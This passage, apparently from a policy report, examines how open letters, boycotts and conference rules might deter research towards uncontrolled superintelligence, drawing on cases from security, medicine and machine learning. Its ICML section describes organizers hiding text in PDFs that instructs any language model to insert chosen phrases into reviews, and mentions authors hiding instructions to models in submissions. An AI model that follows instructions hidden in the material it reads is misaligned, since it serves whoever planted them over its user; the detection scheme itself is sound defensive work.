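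In the two cases where protesters can claim some credit, they named a target, addressed somebody who could comply, asked for something easy to grant and threatened to withhold work that the target wanted. The other cases lacked at least one of these features. Six well-known cases can't establish a rule, especially since most failed petitions are forgotten.

The number of signatures seems to matter much less. KAIST replied within days to the 56 professors who wrote to it. In 2015 Walsh and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and thousands of researchers signed it. By April 2018 governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations for about four years without a ban, because the talks ran by consensus and a minority of states could block any decision.

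But the professors also asked for much less. A president can issue an assurance in an afternoon, and NeurIPS only had to correct a link and some text. Springer Nature would have had to give up its business model, and 3,000 signatures had no visible effect. The successful letters asked for things their targets could easily give up, so their success is weak evidence of whether a letter could stop something that a company badly wants to do.

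### Letters about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's list of open letters shows the number 134,015 beside the statement, apparently its signature count.

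The statement compares poorly with the successful cases. It names no company or project. Only governments could impose the prohibition, and it would not hold unless several of them acted together. It would be extremely expensive for the companies concerned, and signatories do not commit to refusing anything. The 134,015 signatures also do not show how many machine learning researchers disapprove, and a professional norm depends on that number.

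In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with more than 1,100 signatures at launch. The signatories have leverage that most members of the public lack, because the companies depend on their work every day. But signing a letter about the speed of AI development is a threat only if the signatories also say what they will refuse to do, and when. They are a minority in the industry, since OpenAI alone employs about four times as many people. The labs also hire from each other, so someone who resigns over the pace of work at one may end up doing the same work at another.

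Employees could reduce this risk with a conditional pledge. Each would promise to refuse a specified kind of experiment if, say, 300 colleagues made the same promise. The pledge would take effect only when that number was reached, so nobody would have to act alone. Management would also know what it stood to lose.

Researchers would need to choose their demand as carefully as their threat. Suppose that 1,000 of them told the head of one lab that they would not collaborate with it or send it students until he promised not to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. He would gladly promise, since hardly anyone intends to lose control of a machine. KAIST's president could deny any interest in killer robots for the same reason. It would be more useful to demand something that outsiders could check, such as a commitment that the lab will not let its models train their successors unless an independent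 evaluator can stop the run. The lab would be much less likely to agree to this, because it would slow the lab down, and the lab could lose its lead if its competitors made no similar promise.

Open letters can also have an effect without demanding anything. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023, lists reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take such risks seriously, so that the experts would know about each other's concern and know that the others knew. This matters for norms because a researcher who privately disapproves of a project will often keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one.

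However, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed that statement and went on building more capable models. They evidently did not expect to lose standing for work whose dangers they had just acknowledged, and mostly they didn't. Common knowledge that a danger is serious differs from common knowledge that colleagues disapprove of the people who create it. A letter meant to create stigma would have to state that disapproval, and some of the most prominent signatories would probably not sign it.

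### Objections and replies

Analytics India Magazine called the GPT-4chan statement "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher. The sides were unequal, since the signatories included research directors at DeepMind and Apple. According to Fortune, Kilcher complained that he had asked twice for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm and received no answer. Conference authors can reply to an ethics review before their paper is accepted or rejected, whereas the target of a petition usually learns of its judgment at the same time as the public.

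The signatories could answer that posting 30,000 messages through an undisclosed bot is deception even if nobody can identify a victim, as with research done without consent. This seems right, but it justifies condemning only the conduct, and the signatories also wrote that Kilcher himself undermined the responsible practice of AI science. Organizers can make petitions fairer by sending the target their questions first, as the KAIST signatories did, and by stating only facts they can prove. In the KAIST case, Walsh said that Hanwha Systems was on a blacklist for making cluster munitions, and the company replied that its parent made them.

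A boycott can also punish people who had no part in the conduct. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory. Crowder (2018) conceded that he might have a point, but suggested that because the UN talks were unlikely to achieve much, perhaps only extreme actions could slow such weapons down. A university president would probably care less about a boycott of one laboratory. But the students and professors in KAIST's other departments had no say in the center, and they would have lost visits and joint projects.

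Junior researchers are vulnerable whether or not they sign a petition. Dozens of doctoral students signed the GPT-4chan statement, some of them at the university where its two organizers taught. Most or all of them may have signed out of conviction, but a public list gives no way to tell, and a student may also worry that their absence from it will be noticed. The Chinese researchers who stayed away from NeurIPS in 2026 to protect their careers are clearer evidence of pressure. In an undated statement about disputes on social media, NeurIPS asked its community to be mindful of how such statements affect peers and future students. The KAIST letter avoided the problem because all its signatories were professors. Company staff don't have tenure, but a trusted third party could verify their signatures and publish only the number.

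Critics also accuse signatories of selective outrage. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 calling on labs to pause training more powerful models for six months, opponents told Popular Science that it ignored the harm AI companies had already done, such as paying poverty-level wages to Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content. The linguist Emily Bender was more concerned about the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem. People can worry about both present and future harms, and a letter that listed every concern would have no clear demand. But a norm against dangerous AI research needs support from researchers who study present harms, many of whom will not sign a letter that seems to dismiss their subject.

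The KAIST boycott was also selective in its choice of country. Walsh himself said at the time that the United States, China, Russia and Britain were all developing prototypes of autonomous weapons, yet the signatories boycotted a South Korean university. They could reply that they chose a case where they had influence, and that a norm has to start somewhere. That is a reasonable defense of a first case, but it weakens if the next targets are also the ones least able to retaliate. A frontier lab that pays for a professor's computing power is harder to boycott than a lone YouTuber or a foreign university.

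Researchers can also use these tactics against an ethics rule. A venue that adopted a rule on work towards an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a specific target, could comply at once by deleting a paragraph, and would depend on reviewers who do general capability work. In March 2026 NeurIPS gave way within four days over a rule that its organizers said they had never intended. They would presumably hold out longer for a rule they had intended, but only if enough of their authors and reviewers also wanted it.

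## Stricter publication rules in computer security and the life sciences

Venues in other fields have refused papers on ethical grounds for decades. Some of these refusals helped change how people do research and others had little effect, depending mostly on who noticed the breach and whether anyone besides the venue could penalize the researchers.

### The flawed Linux patches

Linux is an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and maintainers check it before accepting it. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a malicious contributor could get a security hole past the maintainers. They used anonymous email addresses to send patches that fixed something minor and introduced a hidden bug. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explained that they had not asked permission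 because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the four leading security conferences, accepted their paper. The conference's program chairs later published an account of what went wrong (IEEE S&P, 2021). The four reviewers' scores had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed up. Because all the reviewers wanted to accept the paper, the committee did not discuss it at its online meeting.

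Outsiders noticed the problem when the authors announced the paper on Twitter. A group of security professionals and academics sent the chairs a letter headed *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, which said that the researchers appeared to have experimented on human subjects, the developers. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board, although the experiment was already over. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the committee kept the paper.

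In April 2021 another project by the same group brought the case back into public view. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university and to re-examine all its earlier contributions. The whole program committee then investigated and concluded that the authors had given the review board too little detail, and that the study broke the principles of the Menlo Report, the 2012 US guidelines for research on information technology. The technical evidence was also weak. Three of the five patches contained bugs, and the Linux developers had rejected all three, though not necessarily because of the bugs.

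The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper. Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or to let it stand as a model for others.

The conference missed two chances to stop this paper. The pressure came from the Linux developers, who could refuse contributions from an entire university, including from people who had nothing to do with the study. The developers have since written their own rules, the Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines*, which say that research on developers "must be distinctly opt-in" and that developers have not consented to being sent deliberately flawed patches. A researcher who breaks these rules will be in trouble with the developers wherever the paper appears, which comes close to meeting the fourth of the five conditions, that the penalty still applies if the work is taken elsewhere.

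### What security conferences now require

IEEE S&P announced an ethics review committee for 2022, citing ICLR's process as a model. It planned a harsher penalty, however, since the committee could reject papers "regardless of their technical merit".

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, August 2026) traces how such rules developed at the four leading security conferences. It draws on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms, interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers, and a search of the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "review board". USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence in 2013. By 2024, 22.3% of accepted papers at the four conferences contained at least one of the search terms. Hantke and colleagues concede that part of the increase may come from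 a growing share of papers that study people. They also report that ethics committees at these conferences only make recommendations and that the program chairs decide, so the committees have less power than IEEE S&P announced in 2021.

USENIX Security went furthest in 2025, when it required an ethics section in every submission. Hantke and colleagues report that organizers rejected over 20% of papers in the first of that year's two cycles, mainly because the section was missing. A slide from the CSET workshop on security experiments quotes the chairs' figures for all breaches of submission policy, which were 245 papers in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, the second cycle had at least 1,160 submissions and a rejection rate of about 9% or less. Authors evidently learned to include the section within months,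 but they may take longer to learn to think about ethics, since two junior interviewees described copying the text from other papers or having a language model write it.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security venues. EuroS&P is the European sister conference of IEEE S&P, and AsiaCCS is the Asian sister conference of CCS. "If relevant" means that the venue makes a requirement conditional or only encourages it.

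| Venue | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Discussion of misuse | Can reject for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | If relevant | Yes |
| IEEE S&P | Required | If relevant | – | Yes |
| CCS | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | Yes |
| NDSS | If relevant | Required | – | Yes |
| EuroS&P | – | Required | – | Yes |
| AsiaCCS | – | – | – | Yes |

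All six venues can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules, but none requires every author to discuss misuse, the topic most relevant to dangerous AI research. The rules mainly protect people the research itself affects, such as the owners of a system that researchers attack.

The ACM CCS paper template for 2026 refers authors to the USENIX policy for details, so security venues copy each other's wording too. It also warns that ethics board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, as the Linux case had shown. The USENIX Security call for 2027 tells authors to address ethical questions before conducting the research.

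Most of the 20 interviewees thought conferences need the right to reject unethical work. One former program chair argued that without any rejections, people inclined to act unethically would have "no incentive" to behave differently. Two interviewees were unconcerned that rejected papers can be published elsewhere, because such papers have "basically no impact". In machine learning, RoBERTa had an impact as a preprint despite being rejected, but the claim may be truer in security, where four conferences dominate. Another interviewee, however, had seen one of the four reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it, so having few outlets helps only if they apply the same standard.

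A senior interviewee said that some questionable studies were possible 15 years ago, but "we can't do them today". If so, the norm has taken hold for at least some kinds of work. However, people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Hantke and colleagues also point out that they missed researchers who never published at these conferences, possibly in some cases for ethical reasons.

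### Human studies and prisoners' organs

Since 1975, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, has included a rule that journals should not publish experiments that violate its principles. Leading medical journals ask authors to state whether an independent committee approved a study on people. An editor can check for this statement quickly, and authors who cannot supply it will struggle to find another respectable journal.

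Governments and funders do much of the enforcement. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Institutions that take federal money for research on people must have review boards. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal regulators suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Journals cannot suspend a university's research, but they can reach researchers whose government or employer does not require ethics approval. These researchers usually comply because getting approval takes some weeks of paperwork and does not require them to give up the project.

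Journals had more trouble with transplant research from China, where a deputy health minister acknowledged in 2005 that surgeons had for years used organs from executed prisoners. In 2011 a group of doctors and ethicists called in *The Lancet* for a boycott of Chinese transplant research. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and other journals announced they would refuse papers that relied on organs from executed prisoners.

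In 2019 the ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* on 445 published studies of transplants in China. Of these, 412 (92.5%) did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) did not report that the donors had consented, yet 73% reported approval from an ethics board. The journals had checked for a statement of ethics approval but had not asked about the donors. Later that year *PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* retracted 15 papers published between 2008 and 2014.

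China announced that from 2015 its hospitals would use organs only from voluntary donors, though critics dispute that it has kept to this. The journals' boycott was one of several pressures on the government, so at most it contributed to the change in official policy. The case also shows that a clear rule can go unenforced for years if editors don't ask authors the question that would reveal a breach.

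### Bird flu and gene-edited babies

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is probably the closest precedent for general capability work, because the knowledge was dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. After they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended in December that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

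The board could only advise, and neither government nor journals had a system for passing the missing details to researchers who needed them. Supporters of publication argued that health authorities could use the mutations to spot dangerous strains in birds. In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting for publication unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months.

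Refusing publication would have come late in any case, since the experiments were complete and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Governments had more influence than the journals. The Dutch authorities made Fouchier obtain an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. From 2014 to 2017, the United States, which had funded both teams, stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause applied only to researchers who wanted American public money.

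In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement condemning the experiment. According to *MIT Technology Review*, he had sent a paper to *Nature* and *JAMA*, but neither published it. *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article he had co-written on the ethics of embryo editing, because he had not disclosed his own experiments.

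By then the twins had been born, so the journals could protect only later children. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. Chinese investigators also found that he had forged ethics approval documents, which shows how easily a researcher can satisfy a journal that asks only for a statement of ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not warned the public.

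Refusing the paper also prevented other scientists from examining the evidence. In 2019 *MIT Technology Review* published excerpts, and experts it consulted pointed out that the team had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. Refusing to publish can therefore hide flaws that would discourage others from trying the same thing.

### How ICML proved 497 cases

Machine learning has its own example of effective refusal, ICML's rejection of 497 papers in 2026, but it concerned reviewing and not research.

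According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the ban, which the organizers called Policy A, covered every stage of reviewing but exempted inadvertent use of language models in tools such as spelling checkers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that reviewers under Policy A had explicitly agreed to it, and that nobody who strongly preferred the more permissive policy had to work under the ban.

To catch violations, the organizers then picked two random phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid text in the PDF that human readers would not see, instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never write the right one by chance. Someone checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had merely pointed out the hidden text. The organizers estimated the probability of even one false accusation among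 all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. They found 795 offending reviews, written by 506 people.

Violations were easy to prove because the organizers had created the evidence themselves and whether someone had broken the rule was a yes-or-no question. The organizers admit that the hidden instruction was easy to avoid, and it probably caught mainly people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. In tests, most language models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

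The organizers could easily punish most of the offenders because those reviewers had submitted papers of their own. Authors must nominate a reviewer for every paper, a rule that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as a way for authors to give back. The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 nominated reviewers. The other 108 offenders were not the nominated reviewers of any active submission, so they had no paper to reject. The organizers deleted their offending reviews and could remove the worst offenders from the reviewer pool, but had few other penalties available.

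For some other abuses, ICML also punishes co-authors. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, hiding instructions to a language model in a submission can lead to the rejection of every paper by the same authors, even if some of them did not know about the instructions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues present this as a reason for group leaders to watch what their students submit. A similar rule for dangerous research would give senior researchers a strong reason to supervise such work, but would be unfair unless everyone could recognize a breach in advance.

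### Which conditions did the work

| Case | Was the rule clear? | Who exposed the breach? | Who imposed the main cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches | Only afterwards | Outside researchers and Linux developers | Linux developers | Withdrawal and stricter rules |
| Human studies without approval | Yes | Editors, who ask for a statement | Governments and funders | Approval became routine |
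| Prisoners' organs | Yes | Outside researchers, years later | Journals | Retractions, with a disputed effect on practice |
| H5N1 | No | An advisory board, before publication | Governments, mainly through funding | Full publication, then funding limits |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes | Journalists and He himself | His university and a court | Dismissal and prison |
| Language models in reviewing | Yes | The organizers | The organizers | 497 rejected papers |

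Law and public funding produced the strongest effects, but they were not always necessary. Linux developers and ICML's organizers imposed heavy penalties without a law because they controlled something researchers needed. Machine learning conferences and funders have that kind of control over doctoral students and university groups, but little over the frontier labs.

Clear rules helped in most of the cases that ended in punishment. Editors can ask whether a committee approved a study, and organizers can ask whether a reviewer used a language model. The H5N1 board instead had to weigh the benefits of a result against its dangers, and experts who had read the same papers split 12 to 6. Reviewers of general capability work would have even less evidence to judge by, because no single paper produces anything like the flu teams' virus.

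The effect of a publication rule depends more on whether outlets agree on it than on how many outlets there are. Medicine has thousands of journals, but the respectable ones all ask for ethics approval, so a paper refused by one for lacking it is likely to be refused by the next. Computer security has only four leading conferences, yet one accepted a paper that another had rejected. Machine learning venues have no shared rule on general capability work.

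Machine learning also lacks people with an obvious reason to complain. Linux developers objected to the study because it wasted their time and abused their trust, and campaigners objected on behalf of executed prisoners. Faster training methods have no comparable victims yet. If these methods help produce an AI system that nobody can control, complaints will come too late for any conference to act on them.

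## What a venue rule on uncontrolled superintelligence could say

No machine learning venue appears to have a rule on uncontrolled superintelligence, and few researchers have publicly asked for one. The position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS would be the natural place to ask, since they publish arguments about what the field should do. In its 2026 call for position papers, ICML welcomes controversial topics and tells reviewers to judge whether a position deserves attention even if they disagree with it. The call's invented examples of good titles include "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning". A paper asking the conference to refuse some kind of AI research would therefore suit the track.

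In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to sort the 191 publicly accessible submissions. About 75% proposed a change to an existing practice, and 17% proposed that the field take up something new. Judging by their titles, none proposed that conferences refuse work on dangerous capabilities. The closest were a call for researchers to stop using nude images without consent, a call for a ban on generative AI in weapon control, and a warning that humanity could gradually lose power to AI. Withdrawn rejections and desk rejections are not public, so such a proposal could have been rejected without appearing among the 191.

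Yang and colleagues suggest that junior researchers avoid papers about new directions because hiring committees may see them as speculation. Reviewers do not seem to share that attitude, since such papers scored 6.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.24 for papers that proposed changing existing practice. The next chance for a public debate is NeurIPS 2026, which will run from December 6 to 13 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*.

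### Four draft rules and two test papers

The following one-sentence drafts are illustrations. No conference has proposed them, and a real rule would need definitions and an appeals process.

- Risk analysis: *Authors who claim a gain of 10% or more in cost or performance across many tasks must explain how others could use it to build AI that people cannot control, and what would prevent this.*
- Exclusion: *We do not accept research whose primary goal is to create an AI system that its developers could not reliably direct or stop.*
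- Safety policy: *Employees of a frontier lab may present papers, and the lab may sponsor the conference, only if it has published the conditions under which it would stop training a model.*
- Honors: *We give no prize, keynote or recruiting space to an organization that lets its models train their successors unless an independent evaluator can stop the run.*

One paper to test the rule on is the university team's method for cutting training costs by 20%. In the other, a frontier lab's AI agents spend several days improving a partly trained model without help. Researchers already run such experiments. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten frontier models acting as research agents each spent six days training the same base model further, on the same budget. The resulting models were then evaluated on 20 benchmarks and by human judges.

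| Condition | Risk analysis | Exclusion | Safety policy | Honors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the university method? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it cover the lab's agent paper? | If the lab claims a general gain | Only if the lab admits the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Would people notice a breach? | Usually, from the abstract | Rarely | Yes | Only with access to the lab's training runs |
| What does a breach cost? | The paper, though compliance takes hours | The paper | The right to present and sponsor | Publicity and easy recruiting |
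| Does the cost follow the work elsewhere? | No | Only if other venues copy the rule | Only if other venues copy the rule | Partly, because colleagues see it |
| Do the people doing the work submit? | The university does, and the lab can stay away | The university does, and the lab can stay away | The university does, and the lab can stay away | The lab loses its booth even if it submits nothing |

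The risk-analysis rule has a good trigger because the trigger is a claim that authors want to make. The university team could avoid the rule by reporting its saving on fewer tasks, but that would weaken the paper. The lab could avoid it more easily by reporting only that agents can do the job, without claiming that its model is better than anyone else's.

The existing checklist questions would not catch such a paper either. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine learning research, answers "N/A" to the checklist item on safeguards, on the grounds that it releases no high-risk models or scraped datasets. That answer is reasonable because the item covers only what authors release.

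The workload would also be too heavy for ethics reviewers. If one in ten ICML submissions had triggered the rule in 2026, each ethics reviewer would have had 44 risk analyses to read. Ordinary reviewers would have to read them instead, and they may not be much better than the authors at judging them.

The exclusion rule copies the form of the NeurIPS weapons clause but works less well, because people who build weapons want them to be lethal, while hardly anyone wants to lose control of an AI system. Even *RSI Arena*, which presents recursive self-improvement as a long-term vision and its own experiment as a practical step towards it, would pass. To reject it, a reviewer would have to show that self-improvement leads to loss of control, and Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes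 of self-improvement.

Organizers could refuse work on "AI that builds its successors with nobody able to stop it." A lab could comply by giving someone the authority and the means to stop the AI, which would itself be a modest improvement.

The safety-policy rule is the easiest to check and the easiest to satisfy, since a lab can write a vague policy and later rewrite it. Requiring an outside auditor to confirm that the lab follows its policy would make the rule more demanding. The rule also penalizes people for their employer's conduct, as the NeurIPS sanctions rule did before the organizers dropped it. Some employees could avoid it by presenting under a university affiliation. More than a third of the company authors in the count of AI startups had one.

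The honors rule requires the least of organizers, because nobody is entitled to a prize and a committee can pass over a candidate without proving anything. Organizers have instead used prizes to reward advances in AI capabilities. According to *המפגש הצנוע של מדעני ה-AI הפך לפסטיבל ענק שכולם רוצים להיות בו*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, OpenAI won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2020 for GPT-3.

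A lab that lost its booth could still recruit nearby. Globes reports that the most important activity at NeurIPS 2025, which drew more than 24,000 people, took place at happy hours, invitation-only dinners and yacht parties. The AI company Cohere sponsored a party on an aircraft carrier. The organizers would also lose money, although trading firms were among that year's top sponsors and might replace some of it.

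### Can a rule define its subject?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a skeptic named Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". This is a fair objection to any rule that depends on recognizing a superintelligence in advance, because authors cannot know whether they are breaking the rule if reviewers cannot say what the word covers.

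A rule can avoid this problem by naming something a system does. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a proposed US law that would ban AI programs capable of surpassing human cognition and resisting human attempts to shut them down. The criterion of surpassing human cognition has the problem Fearon points out, but researchers can test for resistance to shutdown on today's models by giving an agent a task, ordering it to stop and recording what it does.

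A capable system might obey during a test and resist later, so passing would not prove that people can control it. But a conference needs only a question that authors can answer and reviewers can check, such as whether the agents in the paper could change their own training code and whether a person approved each change. In other fields, clear rules like this were easier to enforce than rules that required experts to weigh benefits against dangers.

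### How much do researchers disagree?

A professional norm needs many colleagues who share the concern behind it. The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled them four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures.

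Researchers who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean about 18%. Of the 1,489 who answered some version of the question, 51% put the probability at at least 10%, and 26% put it at at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 round had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median has since doubled to 10%, while the mean has risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can double the median. Researchers have probably become only somewhat more worried.

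Suppose that ICML's reviewers think like these respondents, that each paper gets four reviewers, and that only people who put the risk at 25% or more would object to a paper like the lab's. The chance that at least one of the four would object is

1 − 0.74⁴ ≈ 70%.

The chance that at least three of the four would object is only about 6%. The most likely outcome, at about 42%, is a single objector, like the lone reviewers who raised ethics flags at ICLR.

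About 10% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. Thomas Dietterich, the former president of a leading AI association who helped organize the 2018 journal boycott, declined to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective. The survey may also be biased in the opposite direction, because it recruited people through their publications and frontier labs publish less than they used to. Some frontier lab staff give much higher estimates in public. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Such statements come from people who chose to speak, so they are weak evidence of what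 their colleagues think.

In a newer but much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 what should be done. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what is apparently the same poll and reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. Of the researchers Cybernews polled, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With 103 people, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

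*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. The surveys support this if "significant" means a probability of a few percent or more, but they do not show agreement on what to do about it. A norm can form even if researchers disagree about the probability, because people can condemn a reckless act that will probably turn out harmless. It would be more useful here to know whether researchers think less of a colleague who works on self-improving systems, but none of these surveys seems to include that question.

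### Do the chairs have a mandate?

A few conference organizers, most of whom change from year to year, would be ruling on the future of a whole industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts instead assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organizations.

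Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, expects critics to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that consensus does not require agreement on everything, and he recommends the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its working groups reach agreement by discussing the evidence rather than by voting, express the remaining uncertainty on a standard scale, and record dissent.

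Bommasani wants NeurIPS to advise policymakers and does not propose refusing papers, but organizers could use the same process before writing a rule. A panel would publish what its members agree on about loss of control, and the chairs would cite that statement as their authority. The process would be slow, since the IPCC has produced six reports in 37 years. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry money, and thinks it can manage this much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic for a rule about the sponsors' main project.

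Organizers could get a weaker mandate much faster by asking their authors. Every ICML author needs an account on the conference's submission system, so one optional question there could have reached all 76,159 authors in 2026, almost four times as many people as AI Impacts invited. The chairs could defend a rule against a boycott if most authors supported it, and would learn of majority opposition before having to withdraw the rule publicly.

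Many researchers already want something done. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had more than 1,250 signatures when ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* described it. But its signatories wanted industry and governments to have the option of slowing down, which does not imply that they want conferences to refuse papers.

### Academic freedom

Academic freedom means that researchers may choose their questions and publish their findings without being punished for where these lead. Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies it to a rule on uncontrolled superintelligence, presumably because nobody has proposed such a rule, but many professors would make that argument if someone did.

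Conferences can answer that they already reject about three quarters of submissions, and that a rejected author can still do the work and post it on arXiv. They also already limit research by requiring consent from the people studied and by refusing work on deadlier weapons. The first answer becomes less convincing as a rule becomes more effective, because a rule that creates stigma works by hurting careers, and supervisors would then steer students away from the topic. Supporters should admit that they want to restrict a freedom, and argue that the danger justifies it.

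Venues can still keep the restriction narrow. ICML, for example, could refuse a paper that builds a self-improving system without human control but publish a position paper arguing that somebody should build one. The honors rule raises the fewest concerns about academic freedom because it does not stop anyone from publishing. The safety-policy rule raises the most, since it would bar an interpretability researcher at a lab from presenting because of a company policy the researcher cannot write.

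### Safety research that uses the same methods

A badly drafted rule would hurt research meant to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence. General machine learning and language conferences host most of the peer-reviewed technical work on AI safety, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), so safety researchers could not easily go elsewhere. These researchers often need to produce the behavior they are trying to prevent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes drawing out a system's dangerous capabilities as a necessary part of assessing some hazards, and adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

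The usual reply is that a rule based on purpose would spare such work. This helps the team that trains a deceptive model in order to detect deception, but it also helps the lab with the self-improving agents, which can call its paper an evaluation. *RSI Arena* tests how well agents can develop models, and it is also a step towards having them do so. Reviewers cannot separate the two purposes by reading the introduction, and both may be sincere.

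Reviewers would do better to ask whether the agents in the experiment worked on a small model in isolation or on the lab's strongest one, and whether the paper publishes a method for making the agents more capable or only a measurement. Most safety studies would pass both tests, and the rest would need an exception from people who understand the work.

### Would a rule lead to more secrecy?

Any rule that makes publishing harder gives labs another reason not to publish. If a conference had rejected a paper such as *RSI Arena* and its authors had not posted it elsewhere, regulators and other researchers would know less about what agents can already do, and the labs would continue the same experiments privately.

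Supporters can reply that labs already withhold their most valuable methods for commercial reasons, so a conference rule would change little. That is probably true of methods but less true of measurements, which labs still publish and outsiders need most. The objection therefore counts heavily against the exclusion rule, which removes papers, and less against a risk analysis, which adds a page to them. A conference could also accept a paper with the sensitive steps left out. As the bird flu case shows, it would then need a trusted way to give those steps to people with a good reason to see them.

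### Asking authors to justify the work

Most of these objections are weaker if the conference accepts the paper but makes its authors defend the decision to do the work. A fifth illustrative draft might read: *Authors whose AI system trains or modifies AI models must state who could stop it, how they tested this, and why the result justifies the risk.* The rule would cover *RSI Arena*, *ML-AutoResearch*, and the lab's agent paper, whatever the lab called its goal. It would not cover the university's training method, which is a real gap, but few reviewers would have to condemn their own work to enforce the rule.

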